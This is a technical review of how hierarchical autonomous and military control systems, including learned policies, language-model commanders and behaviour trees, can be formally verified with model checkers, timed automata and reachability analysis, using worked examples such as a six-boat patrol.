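1. The commander divides a board of 20 by 20 hexagons into nine parts, chooses one, and gives its managers an area of 10 by 10 around it.
2. Each manager does the same within that area and gives its operators an area of 5 by 5.
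3. Each operator moves its unit into the smaller area and then moves or attacks within it.

This is closer to how a headquarters works than choosing between "attack" and "defend" many times a second would be. It also resembles the planner in the six-boat example, which divides the sea between two groups. Black designed the scheme so that more levels could be added, each using the same logic.

At every level, the program also chooses among several behaviours. An operator has 11, seven written by hand and four learned, and a manager has 12, five written by hand and seven learned. Another set of networks predicts the final score each behaviour would achieve, and the program uses the one with the highest predicted score.

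Black again trained the lower levels first. Over 10,000 games per behaviour, the best learned operator had a mean score of 144, against 124 for the best hand-written one. But the best hand-written manager, which went for towns in a fixed order of priority, scored 195, against 53 for the best learned one.

The complete hierarchy did not outperform the alternatives in initial tests. This result is useful because papers on hierarchical learning mostly report successes. One possible reason for the hierarchy's performance is that the learned managers trained with operators that all followed the same hand-written behaviour, but in the finished system they had to direct operators that could switch between 11 behaviours. Black accepted this mismatch to keep training efficient.

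Prediction errors may also have contributed. For the two best operator behaviours, the predictions missed the final score by 45 and 33 points on average, while the behaviours' mean scores differed by only about 21 points. Errors this large make it difficult to choose between behaviours with similar scores, though some of the error is probably due to chance in the game.

Learned hierarchies can also handle support work. *Smart Commander* (Si, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to keep a military aircraft fleet ready to fly. A "general commander" decides which missions to accept. Below it, one policy assigns aircraft, another schedules repairs and a third orders spare parts. Si and colleagues report that the hierarchy outperformed both a single-level network and fixed rules in a simulator they built. Deciding which missions a fleet can support is closer to the operational level than any decision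 in the air-combat experiments.

### Language models as commanders

A large language model can take the place of a trained commander without training for the particular task, because it can read a description of the situation and choose from the menu. The model is too slow to steer, but the upper level decides less often, which gives it time to answer. Two experiments from 2026 tested this in video games rather than military systems, but with the same structure.

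In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) had two teams of two compete to hold a zone for eight seconds. About twice a second, Google's Gemma 3 27B model received a description of the game and assigned each team member one of four trained policies: navigate, combat, secure or retreat. The policies acted 12.5 times a second. Every pair of designs played 1,000 games.

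| Match | First team won | Second team won | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model against single-level network | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree against single-level network | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Behaviour tree against language model | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

The behaviour tree is a set of hand-written rules, arranged by order and priority, that decides which behaviour runs at each moment. Hösch and colleagues call its results "statistically equivalent" to the language model's because the difference was not statistically significant. This slightly overstates the finding, since the figures are consistent with no difference but also with the tree winning about 56% of the games that have a winner.

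The single-level network is a fairer comparison here than in the air-combat experiment because it was also trained in stages. It still lost heavily, though not every game. But the network received only what each team member could observe, while the language model received information about the whole team, which may explain part of the result.

Fifteen people also played against the three designs. The language model's team won 25.6% of those games, the behaviour tree's 13.3% and the single-level network's 1.1%. The language model's team had narrowly lost to the behaviour tree's but did better against people, so results against one kind of opponent were a poor guide to results against the other.

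*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026) used a smaller model, Mistral 7B, as the commander. Every five seconds it chose one of four tactics for a squad of five NPCs that shared one trained policy. Against an opponent that changed tactics during the fight, the squad's win rate rose from 11% without the language model to 24% with it. Against an aggressive opponent, the orders made the squad do worse.

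The record of orders helps to explain both results. Of 2,430 orders, 83.8% were to surround the opponent, whatever the type of opponent. Nair and Karim compared the squad with one that had no commander. A comparison with a squad that was always ordered to surround the opponent would show how much the model's choice of orders added, which might be very little.

Both studies used small models that can run on a local computer. Their results are weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 would command, because those models are far more capable. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame test for language models, is weak evidence for the same reason. In that test, a model set the objectives and hand-written functions carried them out. The paper concluded in June 2025 that strategic reasoning was still at an early stage.

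### What the designs leave to check

None of these experiments included an attempt to verify the system against a specification. The three parts of an option are a good guide to the remaining work.

The start set should exclude situations that a lower-level policy cannot handle. In the October design by Selmonaj and colleagues, the commander can order any of the three policies at any decision point. But the policies were trained against a single enemy and receive data only on the nearest one, so an aircraft under the defend policy could fly away from one enemy and straight towards another. Lockheed Martin trained each of its policies for a particular range of positions, so a verifier would have to show that the upper level never uses a policy outside its range. Hösch and colleagues suspect that this sort of problem limited their system's performance, because a switch could leave a policy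 in a state it had not encountered in training. A commander also changes how often each policy encounters each situation, so earlier tests of the policy alone may no longer be representative.

A policy should do what its name suggests, but in the May design by Selmonaj and colleagues it sometimes does not. Aircraft under the fight policy occasionally fled, especially when they greatly outnumbered the enemy. The researchers regard this as a fault, since only the commander should decide when to withdraw. Aircraft under the escape policy can still fire and destroy an enemy, so a navy or air force that needs an order to hold fire would have to add one and block the weapon separately.

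The stop condition must bring each option to an end in time. The 15-step limit in the air-combat design makes this easy to check. Black's wargame is harder to check, because a manager gives a new order only when all its operators have reached their area. A verifier would need to know what happens if an operator can never reach it. Black's learned operators also receive no information from outside their area, so they cannot detect an enemy one hexagon beyond the boundary until it crosses. Whether that is safe depends on how quickly the manager can move the boundary.

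In Si and colleagues' fleet, the policies that assign aircraft and schedule repairs act on the same aircraft, so someone has to check that their orders agree. For instance, an aircraft with a mission shouldn't also be due in a repair bay.

Restricting the language models to a fixed menu of orders makes them easier to verify. Nair and Karim limit the model's answer to a single digit from 0 to 3, so it cannot invent an order. Hösch and colleagues' game has only 16 possible pairs of orders, and the description of the game uses broad categories such as high, medium or low health. If every part of the description is a category, the number of possible descriptions is finite. An engineer could in principle give the model each description, record its orders and compare them with the specification. This check would require the model to give the same answer to the same description every time, but Hösch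 and colleagues' settings made its answers only nearly repeatable. The engineer would also have to repeat the check for every new version of the model.

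## How are separate behaviours combined into a mission?

In most of the learned hierarchies, a trained network decides which behaviour to run. Engineers can instead write the switching rules themselves, as a state machine or behaviour tree that a model checker can search, or describe each behaviour to an algorithm that generates the rules. In every case the behaviours already exist, and someone has to show that they still work correctly when combined into one mission.

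### State machines

A state machine is a list of states, such as "patrol" and "follow", with the events that move the system from one to another. In a hierarchical state machine, a state can contain a smaller machine. A boat's "follow" state might contain "approach", "keep station" and "send photographs". Nesting makes a large machine easier to draw, but it doesn't necessarily make the machine easier to check.

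Hejase, Katis and Mavridou, in *Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems*, describe a method from NASA's Ames Research Center. They applied it to Troupe, a project in which four to ten rovers map an area together. The designers split the overall goal into phases and then into smaller phases. For each phase, they record its goal, tasks, procedures, measurements, resources and constraints. They stop splitting a phase when a short list of settings, such as controller type and speed, is enough to describe it. Each phase then becomes a state, and a phase that contains smaller phases becomes a state that contains a smaller state machine.

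Four types of requirement cover the finished machine:

- **Default entry (17 requirements):** on entering a state that contains a smaller machine, the rover starts in a particular sub-state.
- **Transition (95):** when a given event occurs in a given state, the rover moves to a given new state.
- **Event (45):** an event counts as true exactly when its conditions have held for a set number of time steps.
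- **Settings (39):** each of the lowest states sends the correct settings to the programs that drive the rover.

The engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English, which a NASA tool called FRET translates into logic. A second tool, CoCoSim, translates the state machine, and a model checker tests whether it meets the requirements. Analysing all 196 requirements took 48 minutes and 23 seconds. The transition requirements failed and the others passed.

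One of the failed requirements was that a rover should transmit the data once it had finished mapping a segment of its zone. In the model checker's counterexample, the rover finished the segment and the whole zone at the same moment. Events in higher states take priority, so the rover went straight to its next phase, relaying data. The requirement also referred to the inputs from the previous time step, whereas the machine uses the current ones. The engineers corrected both points in the requirements, which then passed.

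The model checker had found an interaction that the engineers had left out of the requirements. They resolved the disagreement by changing the requirement rather than the machine. The corrected requirement no longer covers a rover that finishes its segment and its zone at the same time, so someone who knows the mission still has to decide whether the last segment's data can wait. The requirements also come from the same breakdown of the mission as the machine. Meeting them shows that the engineers built the machine as planned, but none of them requires the rovers to produce a complete map.

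### A behaviour tree for one boat

A state machine with ten states can need 90 transitions, because each state may lead to the other nine. A behaviour tree replaces most of these transitions with an order of priority. Game developers invented behaviour trees to control characters, and robotics engineers later adopted them.

A signal called a tick enters the tree at its root at regular intervals and passes down to some of the nodes. Each node that receives it returns success, failure or running. There are four basic types of node:

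- A **condition** checks a fact and returns success or failure.
- An **action** does something, and returns running until it has succeeded or failed.
- A **sequence** ticks its children in order. It stops at the first one that returns failure or running, and returns the same result. It succeeds only if all its children succeed.
- A **fallback** also ticks its children in order, but stops at the first one that returns success or running. It fails only if all its children fail.

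One of the navy's six boats could have this tree:

- Sequence (the root)
  - Fallback: keep clear
    - Condition: every neutral vessel is more than 400 m away
    - Action: steer away from the nearest neutral vessel
  - Fallback: carry out the task
    - Sequence: the task is "follow" (condition), then follow the contact (action)
    - Sequence: the task is "block" (condition), then block the contact (action)
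    - Sequence: the task is "return" (condition), then return to harbour (action)
    - Action: patrol

Suppose the boat's task is to follow a contact and a trawler is 350 m away. The tick goes from the root to "keep clear", where the condition fails, so the boat steers away. That action returns "running", the root does the same, and the tick ends. "Carry out the task" receives no tick, so the boat stops following. Once the trawler is more than 400 m away, the condition succeeds and the next tick reaches the follow action. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022), a review by Ögren and Sprague, has an example with the same arrangement, where a subtree called "make sure in safe area" comes first.

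The tree also contains a mistake that is easy to miss. If the boat loses its contact, the follow action fails and the fallback works down its list to "patrol", so the boat patrols when its order is to follow. Unless the interface includes a report of the failure, the group controller will still count the contact as followed.

### When a property survives the combination

Colledanchise and Ögren worked out conditions under which a combined tree keeps the properties of its subtrees. Sprague and Ögren (2018) restate and build on these results in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*. They treat the vehicle and its surroundings as a single state *x*, which the tree advances one step at each tick.

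A tree is "finite time successful" if it always finishes within a fixed time *τ* when it starts in a certain region *R′*. It must also stay in *R′* until it reaches its success region *S*. Suppose that subtrees 1 and 2 both have this property, and that

*S*₁ = *R′*₂ ∪ *S*₂.

Then a sequence of the two also finishes within *τ*₁ + *τ*₂. The condition means that subtree 1 reports success in exactly those states where subtree 2 can finish or has already finished. Subtree 2 stays inside this region while it runs, so it never undoes what subtree 1 achieved. Fallbacks have a similar result under a slightly different condition. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), Colledanchise and Ögren's textbook, explains that a fallback can also enlarge the region from which a tree succeeds. For example, a boat could head straight for harbour and, if that fails, take a longer route around a headland.

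A subtree is safe if, from a given set of starting states, it never enters a forbidden region. It is "safeguarding" if it also finishes in finite time and its starting states include every reachable state within a distance *d* of its success region. If subtree 1 is safeguarding and subtree 2 always changes the state by less than *d* in one tick, a sequence of the two is safe whatever else subtree 2 does.

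For the boat, the forbidden region is anywhere within 200 m of a neutral vessel, and "keep clear" succeeds beyond 400 m. At 30 knots the boat covers about 15 m per second. With one tick per second and the trawler at anchor, no task can bring the boat closer than about 385 m before "keep clear" takes over. The engineers must show that "keep clear" can stop the boat from entering the forbidden region from there, whatever its speed and heading. With one tick every ten seconds, the boat could be at 246 m when "keep clear" takes over, about three seconds from the limit, so the specification should include the tick rate.

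Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues (2024) object in *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* that this kind of model puts the surroundings entirely under the tree's control, so it cannot represent uncertainty such as wind. The same applies to a trawler that suddenly turns towards the boat. The engineers can allow for the trawler's top speed when they choose *d*, but the guarantee then depends on the speed they assumed.

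### Harmless behaviours that fail together

Suppose the follow action has to bring the boat within 300 m of a contact to photograph it, and the contact has anchored right beside a trawler. When the boat comes within 400 m of the trawler, "keep clear" takes over and steers it away. Once the boat is more than 400 m away, the follow action turns it back. The two behaviours can alternate for ever.

Each behaviour finishes when it runs alone, and the boat never breaks the distance rule, but it never takes the photograph. The condition for finishing is not met, because the follow action must pass through states in which "keep clear" has not succeeded. Sprague and Ögren suggest giving the safety behaviour two thresholds, so that it might take control at 400 m and hand it back only at 600 m. This prevents rapid switching, and it guarantees that the task finishes if it can get from the inner region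 to its goal without triggering the safety behaviour again. Two thresholds would not help here, because the boat must take the photograph from a place that is too close to the trawler.

Changing the order of the subtrees can cause a more dangerous failure, even when the subtrees themselves stay the same. If an engineer puts "carry out the task" before "keep clear", the root does not tick "keep clear" until the task succeeds. Patrolling has no end, so it never succeeds, and a patrolling boat never avoids anything.

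Even the correct order is safe only with the right kind of sequence node. In the PyTrees library, a sequence starts again from its first child at each tick. BehaviorTree.cpp also offers a sequence with memory, which resumes at the child that was running. With this node at the root, the boat would stop checking its distance from neutral vessels once it had started to follow a contact. Verification therefore requires knowing how each node behaves, which a drawing of the tree may not show.

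### Checking a tree with BehaVerify

A model checker can search for such failures automatically. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Vanderbilt University that translates a behaviour tree into the input language of the model checker nuXmv. The engineer writes one file containing the tree, its specification and how the surroundings can change. If the model checker finds a counterexample, BehaVerify can draw it as a series of pictures of the tree, one per tick.

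BehaVerify translates a whole tick of the tree into one transition. A simpler translation would make each visit to a node a separate transition, so a tree with 100 nodes could need more than 100 transitions for one tick. If a variable changes during the tick, BehaVerify gives it a numbered version for each possible change. Most versions are calculated from the one before, so they add no states. The number of states therefore depends on the variables' values at the start of the tick and any random choices in the tree or its surroundings, not on the number of nodes.

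Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two translations on a six-core computer with 16 GB of memory, limiting each check to five minutes. They wrote specifications in two standard languages. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what must happen in every run of the system, while computation tree logic (CTL) can also describe what must remain possible.

| Nodes in the tree | One transition per tick: CTL / LTL | One transition per node: CTL / LTL |
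|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 s / 1.31 s | 4.62 s / 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s / 4.27 s | 53.03 s / over 5 min |
| 519 | 0.24 s / 13.62 s | over 5 min / over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s / 153.65 s | over 5 min / over 5 min |

The largest tree is far bigger than the boat's, but its model has only 8,200 possible states, fewer than the 10,816 in the earlier model of a group controller. The table therefore shows how well BehaVerify performs on a large tree in simple surroundings. A test with a smaller tree, for a drone that moves in three dimensions, better shows how it performs in complicated ones. That model had about 7.5 million reachable states, and BehaVerify took 87 seconds to check that the drone stayed within its height limits. After the researchers rewrote the tree to store its memory in ordinary variables, the check took half a second.

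BehaVerify also found a fault in the original drone tree, which came from a published example for another verification tool. The drone is supposed to land when its battery is critical. If the battery first becomes low, the tree starts a navigation behaviour, and a node with memory keeps returning to that behaviour. When the battery then becomes critical, the tree skips the check for a critical battery and the drone does not land. The original specification did not include this requirement, so the earlier tool did not check it. A Mars rover example had a similar priority problem: low power prevented the rover from hibernating during a storm.

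The choice of specification also matters. Suppose a drone moves north, south, east or west at random across a grid. It does not satisfy the requirement that it always eventually reaches its goal, because it could go north and south for ever, but it does satisfy the weaker requirement that it can always still reach its goal. A boat that met only the weaker requirement could still alternate endlessly beside the trawler.

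BehaVerify assumes that every node returns instantly and that the surroundings change only between ticks. It has no built-in way to represent how long an action takes, so an engineer would have to add a variable that counts ticks to check the ten-minute rule. BehaVerify can also generate run-time monitors, and researchers have used its code on underwater vehicles and quadcopters.

### Trees with memory

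Most practical trees have a shared memory, called a blackboard, in which nodes store information for later ticks. Serbinowska and colleagues (2024) proved that the size of this memory determines whether complete checking is possible. If every variable has a finite range, the tree is equivalent to a finite-state machine, and a model checker can in principle search every state. If the memory can hold whole numbers of any size, the tree can compute anything a general-purpose computer can, so no algorithm can decide every question about every tree. Engineers should therefore give each counter a maximum value.

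An earlier version of BehaVerify checked a tree with 20,000 nodes in about 32 seconds. MoVe4BT, a rival tool, checked a similar tree with 200 nodes but produced no result after a minute on one with 250. The comparison slightly favours BehaVerify because its times exclude translation, though Serbinowska and colleagues report that this made no meaningful difference.

The 2024 paper also has an example closer to a military task, in which a drone with limited vision searches a grid for a moving target. The model checker confirms that the drone always finds a target that can move only once every ten turns, but a target that can move once every five turns can escape forever by circling a tree on the grid that blocks the drone's view. A simulation with randomly moving targets might never have produced this tactic.

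### Letting an algorithm write the rules

With state machines and behaviour trees, people write the switching rules and a model checker looks for mistakes. In behaviour composition, an algorithm derives rules that are correct from the start, provided that its descriptions of the behaviours are accurate. De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardiña (2013), in *Automatic behavior composition synthesis*, define the problem with three inputs:

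- The available behaviours are state machines that list what each device can do in each state. An action may have several possible outcomes, which the controller can observe but not choose.
- The environment is another state machine, which describes how actions change the devices' shared surroundings.
- The target behaviour describes a device that the user would like to have but does not.

The output is a controller, a function *P*(*h*, *a*) = *k* that selects the device *k* to carry out the next requested action *a*, given the history *h*. Whatever the outcomes of earlier actions, the controller must always select a device that can perform the requested action, so that the devices together imitate the target.

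De Giacomo and colleagues use three robotic arms as an example. The target is a single arm that prepares a block, cleans it if necessary and paints it. One controller has arm 2 prepare the block, arm 1 clean it and arm 2 paint it, and this always works. Another has arm 3 paint the block instead, but this fails because arm 3 is not in a state from which it can paint after the other arms have prepared and cleaned the block.

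The algorithm works backwards from failure:

1. It lists every pair of a target state and a combined state of the real devices in which the surroundings are the same. It leaves out any pair in which the target may stop but the devices may not.
2. It deletes a pair if the target could request an action that no device can perform with a guarantee of ending in another pair on the list.
3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.
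4. If the pair of starting states is still on the list, a controller exists, and the list contains all the information needed to build it.

The computing time grows polynomially with the number of states in each behaviour, but exponentially with the number of behaviours. If each boat has 10 states, six boats have a million combinations and twelve have a trillion. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, so any algorithm that solves it must take exponential time in the worst case.

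This method suits the tactical level, where a group controller assigns tasks to the boats. The surviving list contains every workable choice, so if one boat is temporarily unavailable, the controller can switch to another without replanning, as long as a workable choice remains. If no controller can imitate the target completely, *Qualitative Approximate Behavior Composition* (2012) offers one that handles only some of the target's possible runs, but no other controller can handle all of those and more. The navy would still have to decide whether it could do without the missing runs.

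Two assumptions make the method hard to use at sea. The controller must know the current state of every device and of the surroundings, which is unrealistic if an enemy is jamming the radio. The model also lets only one device act at each step, but boats move at the same time.

### When a leaf is a learned policy

Any of a tree's leaves, the actions at the ends of its branches, can be a trained network. When a network has few possible inputs, BehaVerify can include it exactly. Serbinowska and colleagues tested this with a drone on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles in 22 squares. The network takes the coordinates of the drone and its goal as four whole numbers and chooses a direction or no move. BehaVerify ran the network on all 10,000 combinations and put the outputs in a table for the model checker.

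They checked two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. The model checker confirmed in under a second that neither would fly the drone into an obstacle. It then took 9 seconds to confirm that the drone always reached any goal that was not itself an obstacle when using the first network. For the second, it took 33 seconds to find a counterexample, in which the drone stopped and never moved again. A single wrong answer can stop a mission if it leaves the drone in the same place, because the network will give the same answer again. This can happen even with an error rate of one in 2,000, which would look excellent in most tests.

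The table grows with the number of possible input combinations, not with the size of the network. A steering policy that takes the position and velocity of two vessels has eight inputs. If each can have 100 values, the table needs 10¹⁶ rows. BehaVerify has other methods for larger or continuous inputs, but the 2026 experiments did not use them.

Sprague and Ögren's design does not require anyone to know how the network behaves. Their tree has an emergency controller, a conventional controller that reliably reaches the goal, and a learned one. The learned controller runs only while the system is safe and a time limit has not passed. After that, the conventional controller takes over. They tested the design in simulation on a standard problem, swinging a pole upright on a moving cart:

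| Controller | Time to finish | Total control effort (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only | 10.3 s | 3.73 |
| Conventional only | 20.2 s | 8.40 |
| Combined tree | 14.8 s | 4.48 |

The combined tree needed only slightly more effort than the network and kept the guarantees of the other two controllers. But a cart and pole have known equations and only four quantities to track. For a boat in traffic, engineers would have to build a conventional controller that always finishes the task and show that it does so without triggering the emergency controller. If they could do that, they might not need the learned controller.

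Without such a backup, engineers cannot show that a sequence containing a learned leaf with unspecified effects will finish. They don't know the states from which the leaf succeeds or how long it takes, so they cannot show that the next behaviour will start in a state it can handle. A model checker also needs some description of the leaf. If the engineer assumes that the leaf does what its name suggests, the proof may be wrong, as it would be for the air-combat "fight" policy that sometimes fled. If the engineer allows any outcome, the model checker will find a counterexample to almost every requirement that the mission makes progress. Behaviour composition has the same difficulty, since its algorithm needs a list of each action's possible outcomes.

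A safeguarding subtree can still protect the boat from a leaf that has no specification, but only against the dangers included in the subtree's definition. "Keep clear" covers only neutral vessels, so it would not stop a learned follow policy from hitting another navy boat or using up the fuel needed to get home.

A behaviour tree may also need to change during a mission, and a proof about the original tree then no longer applies unless it covered the change in advance. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that ordinary behaviour trees are not enough when a robot has to learn, reason about uncertainty or restructure its tree while it is working. Researchers have extended behaviour trees to support these abilities, but no single approach meets every need.

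## What can be proved about a single level?

Model checking suits behaviour trees because a tree chooses from a limited list of behaviours. Other programs in the chain of command need other methods. A planner writes orders, a group controller acts on reports from its boats, and a steering program works with positions and speeds that change continuously. Each method can prove something useful about one level, but only under assumptions about the other levels.

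### Checking an order before it goes out

The planner at the top might be a headquarters staff, a conventional program or a large language model. Engineers cannot search every state of a staff or a language model, but each order is simple enough for them to check before a vehicle receives it.

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, where Byrnes designed his submarine software, developed a check of this kind for uncrewed vehicles. An order consists of goals and constraints. Each goal ends when it succeeds, when it fails, or when the vehicle is about to break a constraint, and the order gives the next goal for each case. The researchers' example mission has five goals: search area A, take a sample there, search area B, meet another vehicle in area C, and go to the recovery position. One constraint is to stay at least 1,000 m from any vessel detected on the surface. The researchers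 call such constraints ethical because a collision, like a weapon, can kill people.

An automated reasoner compares the order with a set of logical rules, including these:

- The mission starts with exactly one goal.
- No ending leads to more than one next goal.
- No goal can come round again.
- Every constraint applies to at least one goal.
- The vehicle can carry out every goal, and can detect when it is about to break any constraint.

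Suppose the navy orders one of its six boats to patrol, with the distance rule as a constraint. If the boat has no sensor that measures the distance to other vessels, the order breaks the last of these rules and should fail the check.

The ban on repeated goals also limits the number of ways an order can play out. With five goals and three possible endings for each, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of endings, so a person or a program can rehearse them all before launch.

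However, the rules allow a mission with no constraints. If the planner leaves out the distance rule, the order still passes, so a person has to notice the omission. The rules that match a vehicle to an order were also difficult to automate. In 2017, the researchers were still working out how to express in their chosen standard language that a vehicle can perform a mission only if it meets all of the mission's requirements.

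The check treats "search area A" as a single step. The search contains loops, and nobody can test it on every possible seabed, so the researchers recommend a time limit. A search that exceeds the limit counts as a failure, for which the order already gives the next goal. The researchers tested missions with success and failure endings in Monterey Bay, but tested the third ending, for constraints, only in simulation.

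### Right decisions from wrong beliefs

A group controller has to make decisions that the order leaves open. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) verify controllers written as rational agents. A rational agent is a program that keeps explicit lists of its beliefs, goals and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). Its rules specify what to do for each combination of goal and beliefs.

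Their method is program model checking, which runs the program itself through every possible execution. An ordinary model checker searches a model that an engineer has written, which may differ from the real program. Checking the program directly removes this source of error, but it is usually much slower.

The method also changes the property that engineers prove. A conventional safety property has the form

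□ ¬bad

where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues prove this instead:

□ B ¬bad

Here B means "the agent believes". They argue that engineers can show that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, even though nobody can be certain what the real world will do.

In one of their case studies, a robot searches a grid of three squares by three for a person buried in rubble. It goes to an unchecked square, looks for the person, and continues until it sees someone or believes that the whole area is empty. The researchers did not model the collapsed buildings. Whenever the program asked its sensors for information, the model checker tried both answers, "person here" and "no person here". It proved two properties:

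- If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
- If the robot never believes that it sees the person, it eventually believes that it has visited all nine squares.

Neither property guarantees that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, the researchers also assumed that the sensors are correct, the robot is always in the square where it believes it is, and the person stays in one place. An automatic logic prover then showed that the robot will find the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

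The assumption about the robot's position matters because the program records the new position before it commands the motors to move. A robot with a jammed wheel could therefore stay in the first square yet record all nine as searched, and both proved properties would still hold.

A second robot lifts the rubble. In one version, it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the person is clear. The researchers could not prove that this robot ever believes the person is free, since the sensors might never report it. They did prove that, once the robot believes it knows where the person is, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

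For the six boats, an engineer could similarly prove that if a group controller believes that nobody is following a contact and that a boat is free, it eventually intends to give a boat the follow task. The proof would remain valid if the radar failed completely, because the property requires nothing of a controller that does not believe there is a contact. The property also has no deadline, so a controller that took an hour to assign the task would satisfy it but break the ten-minute rule.

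The search area has only nine squares. The model checker tries every combination of inputs, so the number of cases grows quickly as the sensors report more facts. Dennis and colleagues also applied the method to satellite control software that its developers had not originally written with verification in mind. They verified only the part that makes decisions, not the separate program that turns continuous readings into yes-or-no beliefs.

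### Plans with deadlines

Timed automata can express the missing deadline. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks, which can limit how long the machine stays in a state or when it may leave. In the notation of UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, the ten-minute rule looks like this:

*detected* ⇝≤10 *followed*

This means that whenever a boat has detected a contact, some boat must be following it within ten minutes.

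Gu (2020) uses timed automata to plan as well as to check in *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles*. The thesis, from Mälardalen University in Sweden, concerns driverless wheel loaders that carry stone between a pile and two crushers in a quarry. It separates route and task planning from driving, much as a chain of command separates the tactical level from the vehicle level.

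The planning tool uses UPPAAL to check whether the vehicles can reach a state in which they have finished every task on time. If they can, UPPAAL produces a sequence of events that leads there, and this sequence becomes the plan. For a single vehicle with 100 tasks at 100 places, the tool found a plan in 14 seconds. Adding vehicles made planning much harder than adding tasks did. The table gives the number of states UPPAAL explored for different numbers of vehicles, with three tasks at three places, on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

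| Vehicles | To find a plan | To check a property in every state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,661 | 3,533 |
| 3 | 159,632 | 344,701 |
| 4 | 2,058,132 | Out of memory |
| 5 | Out of memory | Not reported |

Adding the third vehicle multiplied the number of states in the first column by 96. This is a good reason for the navy to check each group of three boats separately, provided neither group can interfere with the other.

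Gu also developed a version that handles more vehicles. It uses reinforcement learning on simulated runs to identify promising choices, and UPPAAL then searches only those. Computing time grew roughly linearly with the number of vehicles, up to six. UPPAAL can still verify any plan it finds. But if it finds none, a workable plan may still exist among the choices that the learning algorithm ruled out.

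Both versions plan around known obstacles. A vehicle that meets an unexpected obstacle may fall behind schedule or leave its route, and the plan then needs checking again.

### A learned controller with readable rules

People wrote the rules for the rational agents and timed automata, or generated them directly from a description of the task. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) verified a controller that had learned many of its rules. They work for Thales Avionics and used its commercial tools.

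In the video game StarCraft II, the controller directs six marines, an aircraft that heals them, and a tank whose shots damage everything near the target, including friendly units. Its opponents are 16 fast alien creatures that attack at close range. When the game's built-in controllers run both sides, the human ground troops lose.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a marine's health might be mostly "low" and slightly "very low". It has rules such as "if the target's health is very low and no marine is attacking it, the bid to attack it is very high". The controller combines the rules according to how well each fits the situation, and a marine attacks the target with the highest bid.

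A genetic algorithm adjusted the rules and the meanings of words such as "low". In each of 50 generations, it tested 60 candidate controllers in battles, then combined and altered the better ones, for a total of 9,000 battles. JKind, a model checker, then checked the best controller against four specifications.

| Specification | After training | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Give very low priority to healing a marine who is in very good health and not under attack | Failed: priority 0.3, limit 0.25 | Proved |
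| Give a marine a very low bid for a nearly dead target that another marine is already attacking | Proved | No correction needed |
| Do not fire the tank if the shot would hit a weak friendly unit, unless it would also do very high damage to the enemy | Failed: bid 0.55, limit 0.50 | Proved |
| Never fire the tank if the shot would hit any friendly unit | Failed on the same example | Proved, but the force lost its test battle |

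The healing fault came from a single rule, and the researchers fixed it by changing "low" to "very low". They corrected the tank by lowering its safety ratings for shots. The proofs cover every combination of input values.

The controller's structure made these proofs practical. It consists of small blocks with two inputs each and has 150 rules. A single block with all ten inputs and the same vocabulary would need 39,062,500 rules. The researchers trained a reduced version of this single block with about four million rules, and it performed much worse. Most specifications concern only one or two of the controller's blocks, and the rules use ordinary words, so a person can read a counterexample, find the fault and repair it. Repairing a neural network is harder because no single weight corresponds to a rule.

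This structure can reduce performance slightly. Ernest and colleagues also trained a version that replaced the tank's three blocks with one, which increased the number of rules from 75 to 625. That version scored a little higher by the end of training, but they kept the original because it was easier to verify and explain.

The third specification also shows that a proved controller can do something its users may not want. In a test battle, the tank fired at a group of enemies and killed a marine who was close to death. The specification allowed this because it protected only units with somewhat better health. Whether it should protect such a marine is a question for validation.

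The navy could use similar rules to assign contacts. Each boat would have a bid for each contact, and the controller would assign a contact only to a boat whose bid was above 0.50. An engineer could then prove that if a boat doesn't have enough fuel to get home, its bid is always below 0.50. The proof would hold only if the fuel estimate was correct, just as the tank's proofs depend on correct estimates of the damage from each shot. Ernest and colleagues verified the controller but not the game's movement and combat, so they could not prove how many friendly units would survive.

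### Where the boat could be a few seconds from now

At the vehicle level, the distance rule depends on physical movement. Reachability analysis calculates every state that a system could reach from a given set of starting states. If no reachable state breaks the specification, the system is safe for the period that the calculation covers.

Suppose a boat is heading straight for an anchored trawler. The radar gives a distance of 400 m, accurate to within 10 m, and the boat's speed is between 14 and 16 m/s. After *t* seconds on this course, the distance in metres is somewhere between

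390 − 16*t* and 410 − 14*t*.

After 10 seconds the range is 230 to 270 m. After 12 seconds it is 198 to 242 m, so the boat might already have broken the rule. It therefore has to start turning earlier. The same method could show whether the "keep clear" behaviour in the earlier behaviour tree always turns the boat in time.

Turning makes the calculation harder. For a vehicle at position (*x*, *y*) with speed *v*, heading *θ* and rate of turn *ω*, Gu uses these equations:

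*x*′ = *v* cos *θ*, *y*′ = *v* sin *θ*, *θ*′ = *ω*

The prime marks a rate of change. The possible positions no longer form an interval, so a tool usually encloses them in a simpler shape that is slightly too large. This is safe because the shape still contains every position the boat could reach. But the excess can build up at each step until the shape overlaps the forbidden region and causes a false alarm, which limits how far ahead the analysis is useful.

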